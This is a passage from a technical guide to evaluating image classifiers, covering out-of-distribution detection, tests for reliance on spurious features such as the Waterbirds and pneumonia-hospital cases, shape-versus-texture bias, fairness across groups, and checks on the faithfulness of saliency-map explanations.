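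These images are an extreme case because each had already passed ImageNet's original human check as an example of a known class. The 65% figure therefore does not estimate how often a classifier would accept a typical unknown image. EVA-02 may also have learned the same confusions from ImageNet's training labels. But the vision-language models did not learn from those labels, and without negative labels they did no better.

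### No detector is best everywhere

ImageNet's classes cover so much that it is hard to find images that clearly belong to none of them. Krumpl and colleagues avoided this problem by photographing objects as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. Their dataset, ICONIC-444, contains 3.1 million images of 444 classes, such as varieties of wheat, nuts, glass and stones. Staff ran one class at a time through the machine and cleaned it after each run. The four classification tasks range from 7 classes of almond products to 324 classes of food. The table shows the FPR@95 for five of the 22 detectors tested, averaged over the tasks and two types of network.

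| Score | Other food | Non-food objects | Unrelated photographs | Artificial images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8% | 33.6% | 18.9% | 20.3% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 32.4% | 15.9% | 14.1% |
| Energy | 59.8% | 48.6% | 55.5% | 53.8% |
| Confidence | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 62.4% |

GRAM compares patterns of activity in the network's inner layers with those for the training images. It did best by far, but in the almond task, with a ResNet-18, it accepted 58% of cigarette butts. The nearest-neighbour method did much better than confidence here, but much worse on ImageNet-OOD. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that uniform pictures of single objects produce tidier features, which suits detectors that measure distances.

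They also recommend reporting FPR at a threshold that accepts 99% of known images, because a food company can't throw away 5% of its good products. ViM had a good AUROC of 0.94 on non-food objects, but the share of these objects it wrongly accepted rose from 32% at the usual 95% threshold to 57% at the 99% threshold.

The best score also depends on how the network was trained. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained in several ways on four collections of small images. On convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit did best for unknown classes close to the known ones, while scores based on the layout of the features did best for more distant ones. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores were mainly those that measure how badly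 the usual feature directions describe an image. On both kinds of network, simple probability scores were best for finding errors on known classes.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to use the way a network's training features cluster to predict which detectors would suit it. Predictions learned on one convolutional design worked well on another. But for ImageNet networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, the predicted shortlist did only about as well as a random one of the same length, so a developer still has to test several detectors on the actual classifier.

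Choosing the most accurate classifier does not replace testing whether it recognises unknown classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training, and found that a network's accuracy did not reliably predict how well it detected unknown classes.

### Whether these detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better scores can't solve the problem of recognising unknown classes, because a classifier learns only what separates the known classes from one another. If their cat-and-dog classifier relies on ear shape, and an aeroplane's tail produces the features of pointed ears, the classifier will label the aeroplane a cat with high confidence. Confidence and energy scores reflect how clearly the network favours one known class, and distance scores reflect whether the features are unusual. Neither measures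 whether the image belongs to any known class, so the aeroplane can pass both tests although it looks nothing like a cat.

The same mismatch makes detectors flag images they should accept. If a photograph has several correct labels, like the desk with a keyboard and a mouse, the network's uncertainty about which one to give is justified. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores distinguished such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

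To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both known and unknown images. A real detector never gets the unknown examples. With the largest network, a DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 points below perfect. Li and colleagues treat this gap as an error that no score based on the same features can remove. It is better treated as an estimate of that error, because a non-linear oracle might separate more of the images.

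The oracle still did better than every real detector, so the features held much of the information needed to separate known from unknown images, but the detectors couldn't use it. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated the two, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting texture images and images from iNaturalist, so a developer would have to know which unknown images to expect before choosing the directions.

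Two later results fit this account. SigLIP2-g did well on Fi-ImageNet-1k only when it had the true labels. In 19 correctly built tests, Balachandran found that a linear classifier trained on images from both known and unknown classes reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector without examples of the unknown classes could match it.

Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies. Hybrid scores helped on only some sets of images. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outside images improved detection on most benchmarks, but lowered its accuracy on shifted images of known classes by over 10%. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for unknown images similar to those used to train that class. A network trained to put cups and skyscrapers in this class also put bottles and cans there, but not hamsters or mice. Detection did improve with larger networks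 trained on more data, but slowly.

### What partial detection is worth

The argument shows that nobody should expect such a detector to catch every unknown class. It doesn't show that the detector is useless, because catching some of them can still prevent harm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measure this with three quantities. For a classifier whose errors are all equally harmful, they amount to:

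- safety gain, the share of all images on which the classifier is wrong and the detector flags it;
- residual hazard, the share on which the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the answer;
- availability cost, the share on which the classifier is right and the detector flags it anyway.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied these measures to a network that locates runways in images taken during landing. They count an image as dangerous if the network misses the runway or reports one in the wrong place. Their test images show runways, some blurred, foggy or noisy, rather than unknown classes. As with unknown classes, a stricter monitor catches more dangerous errors but usually raises more needless alarms.

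Whether a detector is worth its false alarms depends on how common unknown images are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are unknown and the detector has an FPR@95 of 65%. On average, it accepts 32.5 of the unknown images and flags the other 17.5. It also flags 5% of the 950 known images, or 47.5 on average. Only about 27% of the 65 flagged images are therefore unknown. The next table shows the same calculation for other proportions of unknown images.

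| Unknown images per 1,000 | Unknown images flagged | Known images flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Unknown share of accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 175 | 25 | 88% | 41% |
| 50 | 17.5 | 47.5 | 27% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 49.75 | 3% | 0.3% |

FPR@95 and AUROC are the same in all three rows, but precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the mix of known and unknown images. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, warns that a test with many unknown images makes the flags look more precise. A hospital should therefore estimate the share of unknown images from its own records and use it to recalculate precision.

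In the middle row, the detector lowers the share of unknown images among those the classifier answers from 5% to 3.5%. It catches 17.5 unknown images and causes 47.5 needless checks. It is therefore worth using if letting an unknown image through does more than 2.7 times the harm of a needless check. With only 5 unknown images per 1,000, letting one through would have to do more than 28 times the harm.

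The hospital should be able to do better than these figures because it knows which mistakes to expect. It can check simple facts before the classifier sees the image, as Dario and colleagues do with the aircraft's position. The patient's age in the record identifies a child more reliably than any score does. For hand X-rays and side views, the hospital can collect examples and train an "anything else" class on them, which works well here because the unknown images resemble one another. It then has to test the classifier on misdirected X-rays that were not used in training. Even if none are missed, the rule of three requires about 60 of these X-rays to support the claim's 95% limit.

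## Testing for reliance on spurious features

A classifier can also fail on ordinary chest X-rays if it relies on a spurious feature, such as signs of a portable scanner, rather than the lungs. An assessor who suspects a particular cue can compare accuracy on images where the cue points to the correct class and images where it doesn't, or change the cue in an image and see whether the prediction changes. Both tests require a suspected cue, but interpretability methods may help find cues that nobody suspects.

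### Accuracy in each group

In a group test, assessors divide the test images by class and spurious cue and measure accuracy in each group. They report the lowest accuracy, called the *worst-group accuracy*, and how far it falls below the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

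| Group | Training images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 | 73% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 22% |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | 4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% |

After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 classified every training image correctly, so testing it on those images would not have revealed a problem. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. The average stays high because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training images, so a network that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose only 1.2 points.

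The Waterbirds test set shows each type of bird equally often on land and water backgrounds, because a random sample would contain too few birds on unusual backgrounds to measure accuracy on them. It has 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), made by pasting photos of birds onto backgrounds. A hospital can't create X-rays of rare groups this way, so it has to keep collecting X-rays until those groups are large enough to test.

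A low score in one group doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the spurious cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds, so a classifier that identifies them correctly is marked wrong. If the classifier relies on the background, its accuracy should be lower for both types of bird on the unusual background. If its accuracy on waterbirds is low on both backgrounds, wrong labels or difficult species are a more likely cause. The same study found that one method's worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% when the mix of species within the rare group changed. A good score therefore applies only to the kinds of image in the group tested.

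The worst group can also differ between classifiers. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) therefore also reports *minority-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group with the fewest training images. That group is the same for every classifier, which makes comparisons easier, but a pass mark should be based on worst-group accuracy.

### Varying the strength of the correlation

Developers can get stronger evidence by training the same network several times and changing how often the cue agrees with the class. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) did this with Waterbirds and CelebA in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs; the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. The table shows accuracy after ordinary training.

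| Training images in which cue and class agree | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 84.4% | 93.1% | 62.2% | 93.6% |
| 80% | 83.4% | 91.0% | 62.2% | 92.8% |
| 90% | 76.4% | 88.1% | 61.1% | 92.7% |
| 95% | 71.3% | 85.6% | 57.2% | 93.3% |
| 99% | 48.7% | 75.7% | 45.6% | 93.3% |
| 100% | 30.3% | 66.8% | 40.0% | 93.2% |

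On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell by 13 points as the spurious correlation in the training data rose from 70% to 95%, and by another 41 points as it rose from 95% to 100%. Even a few training examples that break the correlation therefore help a lot. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by 22 points while mean accuracy hardly changed, so someone tracking only the mean would have missed the drop.

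How strongly a network relies on spurious features also depends on the details of its training. At the standard 95% correlation, ordinary ResNet-50s have a worst-group accuracy of 60% in Sagawa and colleagues' study, 71% in Ghaznavi and colleagues', 75% in Le and colleagues' and 73% in Luo, Zhao and Liu's 2026 study in *SAGE*. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the images, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, although average accuracy was still 93.8%. An assessor therefore has to test the network that people will use, rather than look up how strongly ResNet-50s rely on backgrounds.

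### Changing the cue in an image

Comparisons between groups of photographs can mislead because one group may be harder to classify. An intervention test avoids this problem by comparing an image with an edited copy of itself. Removing the copyright tag from a horse picture and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car showed that the older classifier's answers depended on the tag.

Edits can mislead as well, because a network may react to the traces of editing. ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, has a control for this. *Noise or Signal* (2020) describes two edited versions. In Mixed-Same, each object has a new background from another picture of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class, so it carries no information about the label. The measure of reliance is

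background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Suppose a network scores 95% on the original pictures, 88% on Mixed-Same and 78% on Mixed-Rand. The background gap is the 10-point difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. The full drop from the original pictures to Mixed-Rand is 17 points, but 7 of these are also lost on Mixed-Same, where the new background fits the class, so they probably come from the cutting and pasting.

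Assessors can also remove the background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places objects on plain black, plain white and random-noise backgrounds to measure how well models recognise the object alone. Using three backgrounds is sensible because any one of them may be unlike the images a network was trained on.

Sometimes a dataset has no images for a group, meaning a particular combination of class and spurious feature, and testers must create them by editing. Le and colleagues used 20,394 photographs of skin lesions, in which nearly half of the benign lesions but none of the malignant ones had coloured patches on the skin nearby. A classifier could learn that a patch means the lesion is harmless, and no real photograph in the collection would expose the mistake. Le and colleagues therefore digitally added patches beside malignant lesions. A ResNet-50 with an average accuracy of 86.9% scored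 34.4% in its worst group. In *SAGE*, Luo and colleagues tested an ordinary network on skin images with subtler cues, hair and gel bubbles, and it had an AUROC of 0.389. A value so far below 0.5 suggests that the network followed cues that pointed to the wrong class in the test images.

Generative models can make changes that cutting and pasting can't, such as altering a person's age or the season in a landscape, but it is difficult to change only one attribute. A model trained mostly on images of blond women may darken the hair when a user asks it to turn a blond woman into a man. If a hair-colour classifier then changes its answer, the new answer is correct. *SAGE* gives some idea of how well a generator can separate attributes. Luo and colleagues grouped training images by visual similarity and taught an image generator a new word for each cluster. In their example pictures, changing only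 that word changed the background behind a bird or the gender of a celebrity. But the clusters matched single attributes better in some datasets than in others, with a purity of 98% on CelebA and 73% on a set of cats and dogs in different surroundings.

Editing an image is a fair test of whether a classifier relies on a suspected cue if the edit changes only that cue, the correct answer stays the same, and the edited image could plausibly occur in the operational domain.

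| Possible fault | Check |
| --- | --- |
| The edit leaves traces | Make an equally large edit that leaves the cue alone |
| The edit damages the object | Have people label the edited images without knowing what changed |
| The edit changes a second attribute | Compare the other attributes before and after |
| The result looks unlike any real image | Find a few real photographs of the same combination and compare the answers |

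Under the hospital's sample claim, covering text, tokens and other markers may change at most 1% of answers. Suppose covering them changes 3% of answers, but covering patches of the same size elsewhere at the edge of the X-ray changes 2.5%. Most of the effect then comes from the covering itself, and the hospital should find a gentler edit before it rejects the classifier. It should also count changed answers, not just measure accuracy. If covering the markers corrects ten answers and makes ten others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though the markers influenced twenty patients' results.

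### Shape against texture

Texture is a cue that researchers suspect in almost every image classifier. The usual test, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses 1,280 *cue-conflict* images. Each gives an object from one class the surface of something else, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. If a network gives the shape's class for n_s images and the texture's class for n_t, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

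The shape bias formula leaves out every image for which the network named neither the shape nor the texture. A network that names the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20% has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that names the shape in 8%, the texture in 2% and neither in the rest.

A high shape bias doesn't necessarily mean that a network has learned to see as people do. Wolff and colleagues raised a CLIP model's shape bias from 0.60 to 0.96, about the same as people's, by blurring the test images without changing the model's weights. Blurring removes fine texture, so the network has little left to use but shape. The model's accuracy over the whole set of human-comparison tests fell from 78% to 72%. Researchers had suggested that the image generator Imagen has an almost perfect shape bias because it learned to generate pictures. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels,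 and CLIP's shape bias rose to 0.91 when Wolff and colleagues shrank its input to the same size.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the images as well as the formula. In a picture that combines a keyboard's shape with an elephant's texture, the keyboard is unrecognisable. When 88 people classified samples of the images, their agreement about the texture was only 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The test also ignores all answers outside its 16 broad classes. If a network's top choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test records "cat". With all classes allowed, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%, giving a shape bias of 0.16. Restricting the answers to the 16 classes raised these figures to 20% and 30%, and the shape bias to 0.40.

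Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture separately. It has ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries, with 300 images each. The score depends on where the correct class comes in the network's full ranking:

sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct class)

If the correct class comes first, second and fourth for three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities. Kim and colleagues also report each sensitivity separately, because the ratio alone doesn't show whether a network is bad at both.

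Under the new test, a standard ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49 instead of 0.77, and adversarial training, which had seemed to raise shape preference strongly, has no significant effect. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Kim and colleagues judge their test partly by whether its results match what they expected each training method to do, which is weaker evidence than an independent standard would be. The test also measures something slightly different from preference, because a network that can use texture when an image contains nothing else may still prefer shape when both are present.

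Neither test shows that a classifier relies on a *spurious* feature, since texture, for example, is a good way to recognise a strawberry. For the hospital, directly testing whether the classifier relies on signs of the scanner is more useful than any shape score.

### Why benchmarks disagree

Developers have many methods for making a network rely less on a cue. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group DRO, trains mainly on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final layer, on images balanced between groups. On CelebA, Luo and colleagues' method, which generates extra images of rare kinds, raised worst-group accuracy from 44.6% to 85.7% but lowered average accuracy from 95.5% to 90.1%. A developer who selected networks by average accuracy would therefore have rejected the one that did better on its worst group.

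A developer's assurance to a hospital that its classifier was trained with the best method on a standard benchmark is poor evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on spurious features. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) show why in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. In published results for 22 methods, DFR ranked best on the Waterbirds benchmark but second worst on the NICO++ benchmark. In their own runs, a different method ranked best on Waterbirds.

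They propose that a valid benchmark should meet three conditions:

- Ordinary training produces networks that do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different correction methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agrees less with dissimilar ones.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they calculate

K = log (P_reweighted / P_ordinary)

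where each P is the probability that a network gives to the correct labels in the worst group. The reweighted network gives images from small groups more weight in training, which discourages it from using the cue. A high K means that the cue is a large part of what makes the task hard. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so NICO++ is apparently hard for other reasons, and a method that removes reliance on a cue has little to offer there.

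ImageNet-9 fails all three conditions. The standard deviation of accuracy across its groups is only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. This counts against using its original pictures to rank correction methods, but it does not invalidate the background gap, which compares edited versions of the pictures.

Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method by its results on the valid benchmark whose K is closest to the K of one's own data. On five of eight datasets, this did at least as well as averaging over benchmarks, with gains of about 2 points at most. Calculating K requires labels for the cue, and a hospital that has those labels can instead run the group test directly on its own X-rays.

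### A pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that used metal tokens. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% at each of the others. Most Mount Sinai patients were inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, and the software that processed the reports there also counted possible cases as pneumonia.

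Zech and colleagues trained a convolutional network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai together and tested it on new patients.

| Test X-rays | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the combined set than on X-rays from either hospital alone. Within one hospital, it has to tell sick patients from healthy ones by their X-rays, but in the combined set it can also rank every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861.

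A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient were a strong clue, but covering them would not have removed the cue. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The hospital in the sample claim therefore also needs the limits for each scanner type, because a classifier could pass its covered-marker test and still recognise scanners from the rest of the image.

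To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the share of cases from each hospital changed.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH and Mount Sinai | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
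| 9% and 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network scored higher on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and tended to score lower on X-rays from Indiana. The increase is well established. The decline is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and each AUROC there could be off by almost 0.1.

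The original network's AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana was still higher than that of networks trained only on NIH (0.725) or only on Mount Sinai (0.756), although chance could explain the difference. Training on both hospitals may have helped it to recognise pneumonia. The main problem was the test score, which greatly overstated how well the network performed elsewhere.

Restricting a classifier to one hospital doesn't remove such cues. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The two departments used scanners from different makers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images. De Jong and colleagues' tests of pathology models showed that newer and larger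 models have the same problem.

### When a cue is legitimate

Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the background is real evidence about the bird. Whether a classifier may use it depends on what is being claimed about the classifier. Suppose one classifier looks only at the bird and is right 90% of the time on any background, and another looks only at the background. If 5% of birds are in the "wrong" place, the background classifier is right 95% of the time, so it is more accurate. It is less accurate once more than 10% are in the wrong place, and it gets all of those birds wrong however many there are. It might be good enough for a rough count of common birds, but it would be useless for finding waterbirds that nest in forests.

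Some cues predict the label at every site but are still unacceptable. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest tube, so many X-rays that show the condition also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier may learn to detect the tube. It could then pass external validation at every hospital, because doctors use chest tubes everywhere. But in an emergency department it would miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. A group test would expose this if it measured sensitivity separately for patients without a tube.

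The use of a portable scanner is less clearly a spurious feature, because it is real evidence that a patient is very ill, and in the sample claim the classifier only decides which X-rays a radiologist reads first. But the hospital already knows which scanner it used and could move portable-scanner X-rays up the queue without a classifier. It needs the classifier to distinguish between patients imaged with the same scanner.

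### Fairness between groups of people

Assessors can test fairness in the same way, with sex, age or skin colour in place of the background. The aim is to find out whether the classifier works well enough for everyone. This does not always mean stopping it from using such a characteristic, which may be medically relevant.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a classifier works equally well for different groups. Suppose 50 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men have pneumonia. A classifier misses 20 cases in each group and raises 38 false alarms for women and 40 for men. Its accuracy is about 94% for both groups, but it misses 40% of the women with pneumonia and only 10% of the men with it. Measuring accuracy separately for each class within each group, as in Waterbirds, reveals the difference.

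Le and colleagues measure fairness by the gap between a classifier's accuracy on the ordinary test set and its accuracy on a test set balanced so that class and cue are unrelated. The gap is a useful warning, but using it as a target is risky because a developer can close it by making the classifier worse for the group it serves best. The sample claim avoids this by setting a minimum accuracy for every group.

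The group labels need checking too. In CelebA, annotators labelled gender from photographs as one of two values. Bell and colleagues found that CelebA meets their statistical conditions but argue that nobody should use it as a benchmark, because it reinforces views of gender that could harm people who don't fit them. Patients' own answers are a better basis for a hospital's groups. When these are missing, a related attribute may still help. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with group DRO using "wearing lipstick" instead of gender, plus four irrelevant attributes. Its worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% without group DRO.

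Those five attributes and two hair colours already make 64 groups. A hospital that grouped patients by sex, age, scanner and several illnesses would have very few pneumonia patients in some groups, so it should decide before the test which combinations matter most.

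## Choosing an explanation method and checking that it is faithful

Suppose the supplier of the pneumonia classifier shows the hospital a heat map of one X-ray, with the lungs in red and the metal token in blue. The map seems to show that the classifier relies on the lungs. Before counting the map as evidence, the hospital needs to know what the method behind it computes and whether the map is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what the classifier computes.

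### What each method computes

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Which pixels would change the score fastest if they changed slightly? | The network's weights |
| Integrated gradients | How does the difference in score between this image and a baseline divide among the pixels? | The weights and a baseline image |
| Grad-CAM | Which areas of the image contain features that raise the score? | The weights |
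| Layer-wise relevance propagation | How does the score divide among the pixels when traced back through the layers? | The weights |
| Occlusion | How far does the score fall when something covers this region? | Only the outputs |
| Counterfactual image | What small change would flip the answer? | Usually an image generator |
| Concept activation vector | Does the score rise when the features become more "striped"? | The weights and example images |
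| Feature visualisation | Which image excites this part of the network most? | The weights |

The *gradient* describes only how tiny changes to the input affect the score, so it can miss a feature that matters. If a classifier's horse score rises with the amount of visible mane and then levels off, the gradient for a full mane is zero, although removing the mane would lower the score.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced *integrated gradients* to address this. The method adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x′, often plain black, to the actual image x. The attribution of pixel i is

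(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For F = x₁ × x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), both inputs equal α along the path. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, so it also equals α, and its average as α goes from 0 to 1 is ½. Multiplying this average by the change in x₁, which is 1, gives x₁ an attribution of ½, and x₂ gets the same. The attributions add up to the rise in F, which is 1. This property is called *completeness*. The attributions also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. With a black baseline, any black pixel in the image gets 0, even if the classifier relies on it.

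*Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a grid that shows where some feature occurs. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight for the channel, adds up the weighted grids and enlarges the result. A ResNet-50's grid has only 7 by 7 cells, so the enlarged map can't separate a small token from the skin beside it.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the class score before the softmax and passes it back layer by layer, keeping the total constant, as *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains. If a neuron with a relevance of 3 received contributions of 4 and 2, its inputs get 2 and 1. Contributions that nearly cancel cause trouble. With 1.01 and −1.00, a relevance of 1 would split into 101 and −100. A common remedy, which *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations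 with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses, adds a small number ε to the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢwᵢⱼ is neuron i's contribution to neuron j, zⱼ is the sum of j's contributions, and R is relevance. With ε at 0.1, the split becomes about 9.2 and −9.1. These add up to only 0.09, so the rule is more stable but no longer keeps the total constant. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) objects that users have to adjust such settings for each dataset. LRP can also produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

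*Occlusion* needs no access to the weights but is slow. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, covered squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide around every pixel and averaged the drops in the output. They also used LIME, a faster related method that hides random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to predict the output from the regions left visible. The linear models explained only about 43% to 60% of the variation in the networks' outputs, so the LIME maps described a rough approximation of each network.

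Delzer and Bender describe a *counterfactual image* as a copy changed just enough to flip the classifier's decision. It is easy to understand but, like other generated edits, may change more than one feature of the image.

To find a *concept activation vector*, the user collects images with and without a concept and finds the direction in the network's features that separates them. The method then measures how fast the class score rises in that direction. In the toy network from the start, the horse logit has weights of 2 and 0. If the direction for "mane" is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8, or 1.2. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) points out that different example images would give a different direction, and so a different score, for the same network.

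*Feature visualisation* starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The resulting image shows what the unit responds to in general, but it does not explain the network's response to a particular patient's X-ray.

The choice of explanation method depends partly on whether the assessor wants to know where the classifier looks or what it detects there. Fel (2024) argues in *Sparks of Explainability* that attribution maps show only where a model looks. If a map marks the lungs in red, the classifier could be detecting pneumonia, or it could be recognising the scanner from the contrast within the lungs. Concept methods and feature visualisation try to show what the model detects.

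### Why a plausible map is not evidence

People tend to accept a map if it highlights what they would have looked at themselves. If a classifier of chest X-rays relies on a metal token in the image, they may therefore reject a faithful map, which highlights the token, and accept a false one that highlights the lungs.

Some methods produce plausible maps for almost any network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network or training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to its output. An outline of a bird on a plain background looks like an explanation of the answer "bird", regardless of how the network reached that answer.

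Some numerical scores for explanation methods do not measure faithfulness. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from *localisation*, which measures whether a map highlights the object. One localisation score, the pointing game, counts how often the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the object. If a network recognises waterbirds by the water, a faithful method should highlight the water and therefore score poorly.

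### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map each time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. *Guided Backpropagation*, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back, gave nearly the same map however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two kinds of map, also failed this test.

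In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised the labels of over 95% of the training images. Such a network has not learned what each digit looks like, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's prediction.

Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the integrated gradients attributions almost at once, but the bird's outline stayed visible as many more layers were randomised. The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which carries the image's shapes into the map. Someone who looks only at the bright areas could easily mistake a map from an untrained network for one from a trained network. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP also kept the bird's shape after several blocks of layers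 were randomised.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation method to be faithful. A program that used the weights to generate a meaningless random pattern would pass, since new weights would give a new pattern.

### Deleting and inserting regions

If a map is faithful, removing the pixels it ranks highest should lower the classifier's confidence quickly, and restoring them to a blurred image should raise it quickly. Testers plot confidence against the share of pixels removed or restored and measure the area under each curve. A faithful map has a smaller deletion area and a larger insertion area than a random pixel ordering. The results for Grad-CAM maps differ considerably between the classifiers in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) and *AgroVisNet*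 (2026).

| Classifier | Deletion: map | Deletion: random | Insertion: map | Insertion: random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand signs | 0.081 | 0.211 | 0.888 | 0.605 |
| Plant diseases | 0.356 | 0.225 | 0.932 | 0.902 |

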